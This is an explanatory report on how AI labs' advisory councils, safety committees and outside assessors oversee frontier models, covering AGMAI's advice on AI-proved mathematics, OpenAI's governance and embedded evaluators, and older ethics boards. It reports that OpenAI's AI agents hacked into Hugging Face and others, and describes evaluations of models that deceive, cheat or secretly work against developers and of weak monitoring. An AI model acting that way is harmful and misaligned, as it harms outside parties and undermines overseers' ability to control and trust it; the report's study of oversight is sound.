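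OpenAI has less control over this group than over its own councils. It did not appoint the nine members, who are unpaid and can speak publicly and consult anyone they like, subject to confidentiality. The Institute for Advanced Study hosts the group and helps with computing, legal questions and communications. AGMAI will advise any AI company whose models are likely to have a significant effect on mathematics, and has promised to publish its recommendations.

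OpenAI controls what members can see of its unreleased work and has no duty to respond to them. AGMAI's public description includes no rules on how members join or leave, or on what happens if a member takes a job at an AI company, as former advisers to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have done.

### The request to stop, and the survey behind the advice

AGMAI's first recommendation is that labs stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models, but its members wrote the rest assuming the testing would continue.

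They complained that these models "remain inaccessible to the broader scientific community", so a lab could perhaps address much of this complaint by sharing its best model before using it on famous problems. The mathematician Matteo Capucci read the document similarly. In his summary, the labs would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians equitable access to frontier models (Capucci, 2026).

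AGMAI based its recommendations on more than 600 survey replies, which it collected in about a week. Among the other councils, only OpenAI's nonprofit commission is known to have consulted so many people. The survey asked about one situation, in which OpenAI had announced many results without giving details, but AGMAI addressed its advice to every lab. It wrote that "a clear plurality" of respondents supported the recommendations. A plurality can be less than half, and the respondents were volunteers, so the result does not show that most mathematicians agree.

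### What AGMAI wants labs to publish

If a mathematician fully understands a proof and takes responsibility for it, AGMAI wants that person to post a preprint, submit the paper to a journal and give talks about it, as mathematicians normally do. Its more detailed rules are for proofs that nobody at the lab understands.

For these, the lab should search the literature and cite the papers where the relevant ideas first appeared, even if its model found the ideas independently. It should also have a model rewrite each proof as a conventional paper, with a friendly introduction and precise statements. AGMAI argued that language models make both tasks fairly easy, so labs should not leave them to mathematicians. If a model cannot reach the usual standard, the lab should still do the best it can.

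AGMAI recommended that the papers go into scholarly repositories that no AI lab controls. Each paper would have a permanent identifier and a record of later changes, so a company could not quietly alter a proof that other people had already built on. AGMAI also urged labs not to use mathematical results to market their models.

For every result, the lab should disclose the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. Woit had proposed something similar after the Navier–Stokes announcement, comparing it to how experimental scientists describe their methods. He thought a proof produced by typing "solve problem X" might deserve different treatment from one that needed human insight. A reader objected that nobody asks human mathematicians to document their inspiration, and that a computer-checked proof is already more reproducible than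 most research. Woit replied that mathematicians needed to know how these tools produced results in order to decide how to deal with them, and that reproducibility was not the point.

AGMAI also asked labs to formalise their proofs as far as possible. This means rewriting a proof in a language such as Lean, in which a computer can check every step. Formalisation can show that a proof is correct even if no human has followed it. Where it would take too long, AGMAI asked labs to state clearly which parts a computer has checked.

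The rule on failed attempts addresses a gap in earlier announcements. Around the start of August, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems and said that an internal version of its Astra model had solved them for less than $2,000 each. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without success, which makes the price hard to interpret. If OpenAI had tried only those ten problems, each solution would have cost about $2,000. If it had tried 1,000 at the same price, it would have spent $2 million, or $200,000 per solution.

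AGMAI therefore wants any lab that releases many results at once to explain how it chose the problems and how many similarly difficult ones it failed to solve. For a single result, the lab only needs to document how it came to use AI on that problem.

Finally, AGMAI wants labs to help pay for the work of understanding their proofs, in proportion to how important and complex the results are. Existing nonprofits with experience distributing funds would choose the recipients, rather than the labs or AGMAI itself.

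### OpenAI's release of 6 October

A week after the recommendations appeared, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the closest thing to a public response to AGMAI, OpenAI wrote that it had been consulting the group and had drawn on its "advice" and "public recommendations".

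That wording suggests that AGMAI also advised OpenAI privately. No such advice appears to be public, and OpenAI is not known to have replied to the recommendations point by point. The private advice may have been only informal answers to questions, or it may have dealt with confidential results. If it included substantial recommendations, AGMAI's promise to publish would seem to cover them.

The table compares the October release with the ten results from August, which OpenAI published before AGMAI existed.

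| AGMAI's request | OpenAI's ten results, August | OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, 6 October |
|---|---|---|
| No testing on models that others cannot use | Internal version of Astra | Unreleased internal model |
| Thorough citations and readable papers | Unclear | OpenAI promised further improvements in future releases |
| A scholarly repository that no lab controls | OpenAI's own repository | OpenAI's own repository on GitHub, with procedures for revisions and citations |
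| Prompts, time and cost | Less than $2,000 per problem | Mostly a single prompt, and about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing on average |
| Formal proofs | Proofs in Lean | Proofs in Lean, though it is unclear for how many results |
| An account of failed attempts | No count | About 4,000 problems tried |

The last row is the best candidate for a documented effect. OpenAI left out the number of attempts in August and supplied it in October, after AGMAI asked for it. The company credits the group with influencing the release, but others had made similar demands, so AGMAI may not deserve all the credit.

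The figure of 4,000 allows a rough estimate of how often the model succeeded:

372 ÷ 4,000 ≈ 9 percent

722 ÷ 4,000 ≈ 18 percent

The first figure assumes that each group of results settled one of the problems tried, and the second assumes that each manuscript did. Neither is likely to be exactly right. The total also does not show whether the unsolved problems were harder than the solved ones, which is why AGMAI had asked about problems of comparable difficulty.

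OpenAI's cost disclosures and use of Lean are weaker evidence of AGMAI's influence, because the company was already doing both in August. A few days before OpenAI's August release, Anthropic had also disclosed the $100,000 cost of a cryptography project and some of the prompts.

The October figures on effort are useful, but they don't show the effort behind each result. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reported that most results came from one prompt to one AI agent. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* gave the average as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. A few proofs could have taken far longer than the average, and the figures don't include the cost in dollars.

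OpenAI controls the GitHub repository, so the release did not meet AGMAI's request for independence. The company said it was still looking for a community-hosted alternative that met the request. The recommendations had appeared only a week earlier, so OpenAI may just have needed more time.

A lack of time does not explain why OpenAI did not follow the opening request, because the company could have held the results back or given outside mathematicians access to the model first. It is not known to have explained publicly why it did neither.

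The Association for Human Mathematics, which accused OpenAI of ignoring that request, also called the release of more than 700 files at once "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. However, AGMAI had told labs that already had significant results to release them responsibly "as soon as possible", so OpenAI can fairly say that publishing quickly was part of the advice.

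### Two later releases

On 26 October OpenAI announced three more discoveries, in harmonic analysis, complexity theory and quantum field theory. One refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long computers must take to solve certain logic problems.

This time OpenAI tried harder to help people understand the results. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as "raw research data" and says it asked outside experts to serve as "shepherds" who would organise groups to study them. The experts recommended three different release strategies.

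The new approach fits AGMAI's view that a lab must make sure human understanding follows its results. It fits less well with AGMAI's principle that the mathematical community should lead that work, because OpenAI chose which experts to ask. Still, the variety of strategies suggests that the experts had some influence over the release. OpenAI attributed the changes in its process to feedback from the academic communities concerned, so the idea may not have come from AGMAI. It is unclear whether OpenAI paid for any of the work through an independent nonprofit, as AGMAI wanted.

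Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis came with a machine-checked proof in Lean, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Experts can evidently understand an AI result quickly when it matters to their own work. The 722 manuscripts of early October are a harder case, because many will interest only a few specialists, who may not have time to read them.

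Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is a useful test of whether the recommendations reach beyond OpenAI. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that by early September the company had already used an unreleased research version of its Claude model to improve on decades-old work on the problem. OpenAI was therefore not the only company engaged in the practice that AGMAI criticised.

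Levent Alpöge released the full proof on 20 November. Its 17 million lines of Lean fully met AGMAI's request for a formal proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

It is harder to decide which of AGMAI's other rules apply. If Alpöge fully understood the proof, he could follow the ordinary route of a preprint, peer review and talks. But he said he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). That suggests the more detailed rules applied, at least at first. Nobody could read 17 million lines of code in a few days. Mathematicians have a much better chance of studying the version that followed on 25 November, which is about 220 times shorter.

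It is unclear how fully Anthropic met the requests on prompts, cost and citations. The company is not known to have consulted AGMAI or committed to the recommendations, so where the release matches them, there is no evidence that AGMAI was the reason.

### Should mathematicians spend their time on this?

Hairer joined even though he expected criticism for it. AI companies had been publishing major results on their own websites with what he considered "abject levels of scholarship". He argued that mathematicians could hardly complain when nothing improved if they refused to explain how to do better. He thought this held whether or not OpenAI had asked in good faith. He had also signed a protest that called on the companies to address these problems urgently, and felt it would be hypocritical to refuse the first chance to talk to them.

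The mathematician Jérôme Buzzi replied to Hairer that the companies could simply have hired academics. He thought mathematicians would do better to organise themselves and learn what the new tools can do.

OpenAI's conduct since then partly supports each of them. The company changed how it publishes results and said AGMAI had influenced it. But the changes that can be linked to the advice were easy for OpenAI to make, and it did not follow the request that would have limited its use of its best model. Buzzi's argument about hiring also leaves out a benefit of public advice. A mathematician on OpenAI's staff could have improved its papers, but would probably not have given other labs, journal editors and critics a standard to apply.

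The Association for Human Mathematics prefers a boycott, but that might not work any better. One commenter on Woit's post thought the labs would lose only a modest share of their revenue even if every academic stopped using AI. Another replied that the labs depend on customers' trust, and that few businesses would want to buy tools from a company that might use its stronger internal models to compete with them.

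Mathematicians have organised themselves as well as advising the companies. On 22 and 23 October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard to discuss how the profession should adapt. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that universities give credit, including in hiring and promotion, to people who turn a verified AI proof into readable mathematics. Such credit could encourage mathematicians to do the work that AGMAI wants the labs to fund. The participants also called for lasting partnerships with industry, as long as the mathematics community guides them.

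## The bodies that decide on model safety

The mathematicians in AGMAI asked OpenAI to stop using an unreleased model on advanced problems but could not force it to. At OpenAI, executives decide whether to release a model, and a committee of the nonprofit parent's board can hold back a release on safety grounds. Anthropic's executives answer to a board of directors, and a separate trust has the right to elect most of its members. Both companies let outside research groups examine models and documents that the public cannot see, but these groups have no vote.

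### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had four members in November 2025, all directors of the company. Its chair, Zico Kolter, runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Paul Nakasone, a retired general, was also a member. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, left the committee in 2024, which made it more independent of the executives whose decisions it reviews.

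Kolter told O'Brien that the committee can "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". This is probably more useful in practice than the power to ban a model outright, because a company that has paid to train a model would usually rather fix it than abandon it. Kolter said the committee's subjects include whether models could help people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, the security of OpenAI's models, and the effects of chatbots on mental health.

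The committee was already more than a year old when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. California and Delaware made Kolter's oversight a key part of their terms for allowing the restructuring. He is the only person named in California's agreement apart from the attorney general, Rob Bonta. Kolter said the terms largely confirmed powers the committee already had. Without them, OpenAI, which had created the committee itself, might have weakened it when it became inconvenient. Doing so now could breach the company's agreement with California.

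Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how often the committee has used its power. Kolter declined to say whether it had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. A committee that had never stopped a release might still be effective if executives fixed problems because they expected it to object, or it might approve whatever they proposed.

Nathan Calvin of the AI policy nonprofit Encode, one of OpenAI's sharper critics, told O'Brien he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff. Without staff, directors who have other full-time jobs cannot check a safety case and must depend on the company's account of its models. Not For Private Gain's review had found no sign of such staff by September 2026.

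### Paul Christiano joins the committee

On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee. From 2017 to 2021 Christiano led research at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the same problem.

Like Kolter, Christiano attends meetings of the commercial company's board as a nonvoting observer, so he counts as the second nonprofit-only director that the attorneys general had required. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of the company, calculates that he arrived about six weeks before the deadline and describes the timing as closer to public relations than to careful governance. That summer, OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had hacked into the software company Hugging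 Face and others.

OpenAI probably would not have chosen Christiano if it only wanted reassurance. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three, though he called these subjective estimates, not the output of a precise model. He also wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that developers should slow down where necessary.

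He added that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge all AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Because the committee's proceedings are confidential, its own work is hard to judge by that standard.

Christiano has also kept a post as a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates frontier models. The Foundation says that in that role he will recuse himself from all OpenAI-related matters and all model evaluations. This addresses the obvious conflict of interest, but the government also loses his help with the evaluations he knows best.

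### The Safety Advisory Group

Most safety decisions at OpenAI start well below the board. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, reviews the evidence about a model's most serious risks and recommends what to do. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's main policy on severe risks, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision on whether to release the model. The Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

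OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet AI safety laws in California and the European Union, describes the process in more detail. Before releasing a model, OpenAI tests whether it has reached a new level of danger in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. For example, a model reaches the second of three levels for biological and chemical threats if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat.

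OpenAI then judges whether its safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. If they do not, it says it will not release the model without stronger ones. When it judges the safeguards sufficient, the company must write down why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what could make that judgment wrong. This document draws on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations.

OpenAI's leaders can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, as they can the well-being council's. But the advisory group has a defined place in the process before a release, and it considers whether the model is safe enough, which is a much harder question for executives to avoid. It can also propose changes to the framework itself. OpenAI must present important changes to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight" and publish them, with its reasons, within 30 days. The framework does not require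 the committee to approve them.

Under European law, the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides OpenAI's models in the EU, also oversee the same risks.

### The Mission Advisory Council

A third OpenAI body, the Mission Advisory Council, is much less well known. Its clearest public mention is in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an October 2026 letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom the company had just dismissed. They addressed it to the council, the Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group "because you hold oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI".

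Little else about the council seems to be public, including who its members are, who appoints them and whether they can decide anything. The *Frontier Governance Framework* does not mention it. The letter is worded as if everyone who received it was familiar with OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The members may therefore be insiders, or may see more of the company's internal work than the well-being council is known to see, but this is only an inference from one sentence. The three former employees may also have used "oversight" loosely, for a group that has influence but no formal power.

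The letter asked the three bodies to make sure OpenAI kept its promise to bring outside safety auditors into the company. Its writers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end or narrow its work with METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that assesses the risk of people losing control of AI. Korbak, METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, said OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR.

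OpenAI denied this. It told NPR (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026) that all three had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns", and strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company had not disclosed its specific reasons. Without them, outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

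The published replies to the letter came from OpenAI's management. None of the three bodies appears to have answered it publicly, though they may have looked into it privately. If employees come to believe they could lose their jobs for talking to outside reviewers, the Safety and Security Committee will probably learn less about the company too, because it relies on many of the same people for information.

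### How Anthropic's trust chooses directors

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust affects safety decisions less directly, by choosing directors. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), Anthropic explained that the trust holds a special class of shares whose only real use is to elect and remove directors. The number of directors it could elect was to grow in stages to a majority of the board.

The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so Anthropic's managers do not formally choose them. Under the 2023 design, a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent. This was meant as a safeguard in case the arrangement worked badly, but it also makes the trust's independence depend on stockholders continuing to accept it.

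In May 2025 the trust appointed Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. His experience was in business and philanthropy, not AI safety, which shows how general the trust's influence is. The trustees can choose people they think will take the company's mission seriously, but those people then have to use their own judgment.

Unlike OpenAI's committee, the trust cannot stop a model just before its release. It could replace directors who had tolerated a dangerous decision, and the new board could dismiss the chief executive, but this might take months. The trust therefore depends on learning of problems early and on directors who are willing to act. Anthropic's executives make the more immediate decisions. Under the 2024 version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer were to make the final decision on whether a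 model's safeguards were sufficient, and then inform the board and the trust. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, also announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

### METR's reviews

Outside reviewers can help with a lack of information but not a lack of power. METR reviewed several AI companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw chain of thought (the text it writes while working through a problem). METR also received private information about how the companies used and monitored AI internally. It wrote each company a confidential report, and the companies approved which private facts could appear in the public report.

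METR designed these reviews to recur at intervals rather than be tied to product launches. They can therefore cover a model that a company uses internally for months before selling it, but the company can release models without waiting for METR.

In October 2026 METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk was low that misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, would cause catastrophic harm. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

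That reasoning is uncomfortable for Anthropic because its models keep becoming more capable. METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the same methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

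Anthropic let METR see material that weakened the company's case and then criticise the company in public. No advisory council at a frontier lab is known to have done both. But METR could not require Anthropic to improve its monitoring, or to delay a model until it had done so.

### The assessors inside OpenAI

OpenAI announced a closer form of review on 16 November 2026. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic had promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as an employee, and on 12 September Altman promised similar "employee-like access". OpenAI then signed agreements with four organisations to examine its models and safeguards, mostly during training and internal use.

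| Assessor | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, to follow |
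| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; a fuller assessment planned for 2027 |

#### What the assessors can see

Transluce's access is unusually deep for outsiders but narrower than Altman promised. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's staff will see at least one internal-only model, raw chains of thought and many records from earlier training and tests, but that this is "not comparable" to an employee's access. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

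OpenAI also restricts assessors' conversations with its employees. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Employees know where a company's tests are weakest, so an assessor who cannot speak to them freely may not think to ask about the worst problem.

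OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that embedded assessment has no established standards yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. A company has good reasons to limit what visitors can read, since Slack messages contain trade secrets and private remarks about colleagues, but those reasons do not explain why Altman promised wider access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the company was retreating from Altman's pledge.

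The first public dispute came within three weeks. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo's original plan had also included internal use and OpenAI's ability to detect misbehaviour, and that scope may be too narrow to assess either. OpenAI called the complaint a mischaracterisation, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). The dispute was still unresolved in early December.

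#### Disputes and conflicts of interest

Under its agreement, Transluce must first raise such disagreements with its contact at OpenAI, and can then take them to executives and the Safety and Security Committee. If that is not enough, it can also approach the committee directly. The well-being council has no known right to do this.

OpenAI's protocols also include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, but OpenAI supplies computing power, devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are reasonable grounds, but a company that approves its own reviewers could also use them to keep out a difficult reviewer.

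Goodfire is the least like an independent auditor. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked like contract work. He also cited a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but the possibility of a later sale would still give Goodfire a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

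#### What the assessors can publish

The assessors from Apollo Research write their own reports, but OpenAI reads them first. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't request a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI will not confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls the right to discuss these limits an essential part of the agreement.

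Transluce faces a stricter rule on unreleased models and cannot publish any results about them. It will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee. If Transluce found something alarming in an internal model, the committee would learn of it but the public would not, and the committee's deliberations would also be secret.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. This is common practice for security flaws, because announcing a flaw early would help attackers. Delay is harder to justify when an assessor finds that OpenAI's tests miss deception in a model people already use, since those people might want to know immediately.

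### Access, publication and power compared

| Body | What it can see | What it publishes | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and Security Committee (decides) | Board information on safety decisions, and Transluce's full findings | Almost nothing about its decisions | Delay or halt a release |
| Apollo and Transluce at OpenAI (review) | Selected models and records, and some approved employees | Their own reports, after OpenAI's redactions | Criticise OpenAI; Transluce can also appeal to the committee |
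| METR on Anthropic's risk report (reviews) | The published report and some withheld examples | Its own conclusions | Criticise Anthropic in public |
| OpenAI's well-being council (advises) | What OpenAI chooses to show it | No known reports | Object, usually in private |

The reviewers and the committee could strengthen each other, because Transluce can find problems that the committee may lack the staff to find, and the committee can delay a model, which Transluce cannot do. This depends on the committee acting on the findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in decisions. OpenAI has not publicly promised to hold back a model if an assessor recommends doing so.

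Neither AGMAI nor any advisory council convened by OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta since 2024 has a publicly stated role in deciding whether to release a model. OpenAI says the well-being council's job is to advise the company, "pose questions" and help define healthy interactions. The *Frontier Governance Framework* says only that OpenAI "may" ask outside experts for opinions to help the Safety Advisory Group assess a proposed release. Those experts could include members of the well-being council.

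The framework would also be a poor fit for the council's concerns. Its examples of severe harm include a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion of damage. A chatbot that gradually made many users dependent on it, or contributed to suicides in separate households, could do great harm without causing such an incident. The framework covers manipulation, but its examples are influence operations and election interference.

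The Safety and Security Committee could have filled this gap for adult mode, which OpenAI's executives pursued despite the well-being council's objections. Kolter had told O'Brien months earlier that the committee's work included chatbots' effects on mental health. It is not public whether the committee considered adult mode or whether anyone told it that the council had objected.

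## How the newer councils differ from earlier ethics boards

Between 2016 and 2022, several technology companies set up ethics boards to judge whether their AI work was ethically acceptable. Axon's board had a public promise of consultation and a report of its own in which it could object, both of which OpenAI's well-being council lacked when the company overruled it on adult mode. Google's 2019 council was the best known of the earlier boards but not a typical one, and it is largely responsible for the impression that the newer councils have narrower subjects, more practitioners and less interest in moral questions.

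### Three ethics boards

In February 2016, DeepMind, an AI company that Google bought in 2014, founded a health unit and announced nine unpaid independent reviewers. It gave them £50,000 a year for a secretariat and outside experts. In its first annual report, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) disclosed that it had spent £59,315, and DeepMind raised its budget. The panel published a second report in June 2018. That November, DeepMind announced it was handing the health unit to Google, which ended the panel, as Research Professional News reported.

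Google introduced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019, with eight members and four meetings planned that year. Bloomberg's *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry* reports that within a week one member had declined the invitation and staff were petitioning against another. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to employee criticism* says thousands of employees wanted Google to remove Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigrants. Google closed the council on 4 April, before its first meeting.

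Axon, which makes Taser stun weapons and police body cameras, formed its ethics board in 2018. In May 2022 the members voted 8 to 4 against even a small trial of a Taser-equipped drone. On 2 June, nine days after a gunman attacked a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such drones for schools, a use the board had never evaluated. Nine of the 12 members resigned four days later, writing in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) that they had "lost faith in Axon's ability to be a responsible partner". Schuett and colleagues give the board's size as 11, which was correct in 2019.

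### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board is a rare outside body whose decisions bind the company that created it. It decides whether Meta was right to remove particular posts or leave them up, and Meta must comply, according to the Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*. The board also recommends policy changes, which Meta can reject but must answer. In September 2026, it made Facebook take down deepfakes of a local politician in Scotland and a Muslim campaigner, and gave Meta nine recommendations, as Constantin reported in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* (2026).

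*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026), written by two of the board's members, reports that the board has issued more than 200 binding decisions and more than 300 recommendations. The board estimates that Meta has adopted about 75 percent of the recommendations at least in part.

Meta's Oversight Board has cost far more than any advisory council. Meta has given it over $280 million (Tolomia 2026, *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running*). The money goes into an irrevocable trust, so Meta cannot take it back after a ruling it dislikes, though it can still decide how much to add. In May 2026, Meta committed to funding the board through 2028, but it had not yet transferred all of the 2028 money, and the two sides were still discussing the board's future. Meta also renewed its promise to respond publicly to the board's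 recommendations (Carozza, *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*).

The Oversight Board's binding power is narrow. It can make Facebook delete a deepfake, but it cannot order Meta to withdraw an AI model. Its members would also like to work with AI companies, but Meta has not moved forward with the changes to the board's legal documents that this would require. By July 2026 no other company had publicly shown interest, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*.

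Yoshino and Lemos want the frontier labs to create their own bodies with secure funding, fixed and staggered terms, published reasons, and a duty on the company to respond to both decisions and advice. No advisory council formed since 2024 is known to have all four features, and most have none.

### The bodies side by side

In the table, "unknown" means that public sources do not settle the question.

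| Body | Who appoints | Remit | What members can see | Is advice published? | Must the company answer? | How members leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Health reviewers, 2016–18 | A DeepMind co-founder chose the first nine | Health products and patient data | Almost everything | Yes, yearly | No known duty, but it did | One-year terms at first; ended with the unit's transfer |
| Google's council, 2019 | Google | Hard cases under its AI principles | Never met | Report planned, none issued | No known duty | Due to serve for 2019; Google closed it |
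| Axon's ethics board, 2018–22 | Axon at first, later with members' approval | AI and policing technology | Detailed answers from engineers | Yes | Promised to consult, not to answer | Nine of 12 resigned |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Mostly the board itself | Posts and content policy | Cases, and Meta's answers to questions | Yes | Yes; case decisions also bind | Fixed terms |
| Meta Advisory Group, 2024 | Mark Zuckerberg | Business strategy | Apparently product plans | No | No known duty | No public rules; three took posts at Meta |
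| OpenAI's nonprofit commission, 2025 | OpenAI | Philanthropy | Senior AI researchers | Yes, in full | Board promised only to consider it | Disbanded after reporting |
| Anthropic's national security council | Anthropic | Government uses of AI | Unknown | No | No known duty | Unknown |
| Anthropic's economists | Anthropic | AI's economic effects | Some of its research | Only in Anthropic's own papers | No known duty | No public rules; one joined the staff |
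| Anthropic's educators | Anthropic | Claude in universities | Some existing tools | No | No known duty | Unknown |
| OpenAI's well-being council | OpenAI | Healthy use of ChatGPT | What OpenAI presents | No | No known duty | No public rules; two left the list |
| AGMAI | Its own members | AI and mathematics | What labs choose to share | Yes | No | No public rules |

### Subjects, members and purpose

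Only Google's council dealt with AI ethics in general, and even its first task was specific. Bryson (2019), a member, wrote in *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC* that the council was going to spend an entire day on a draft policy for face recognition. DeepMind's reviewers examined a handful of hospital projects, above all Streams, an app that alerts doctors and nurses to patients with damaged kidneys. Axon's board kept to policing technology. OpenAI's well-being council has a broader subject than DeepMind's reviewers or Axon's board, since it covers the healthy use of ChatGPT by people of all ages.

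Ethicists were also a minority on the earlier boards. Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) listed eight people, including a behavioural economist, a mathematician and a former deputy secretary of state, and described only Bryson and the philosopher Luciano Floridi as experts in ethics. Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who picked its reviewers, wrote that DeepMind needed people "to yell at us". He looked for people who knew fields such as clinical outcomes and were known for plain speaking.

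The companies may have become less willing to invite likely opponents. The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) says that Axon asked civil liberties and racial justice advocates to join its board. Most declined, some because members had to sign confidentiality agreements. More than 40 organisations published a letter insisting that the board give priority to people from heavily policed communities, and the members later conceded that they were not as diverse as they should be. Nobody on Anthropic's national security council is known to have worked for a civil liberties group, though Anthropic may have invited people from such groups who declined. AGMAI includes a critic of the labs, Martin Hairer, but OpenAI did not appoint him. Hairer wrote that the group's main aim is to represent the interests of mathematicians, whereas company-appointed advisers usually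 speak only for themselves.

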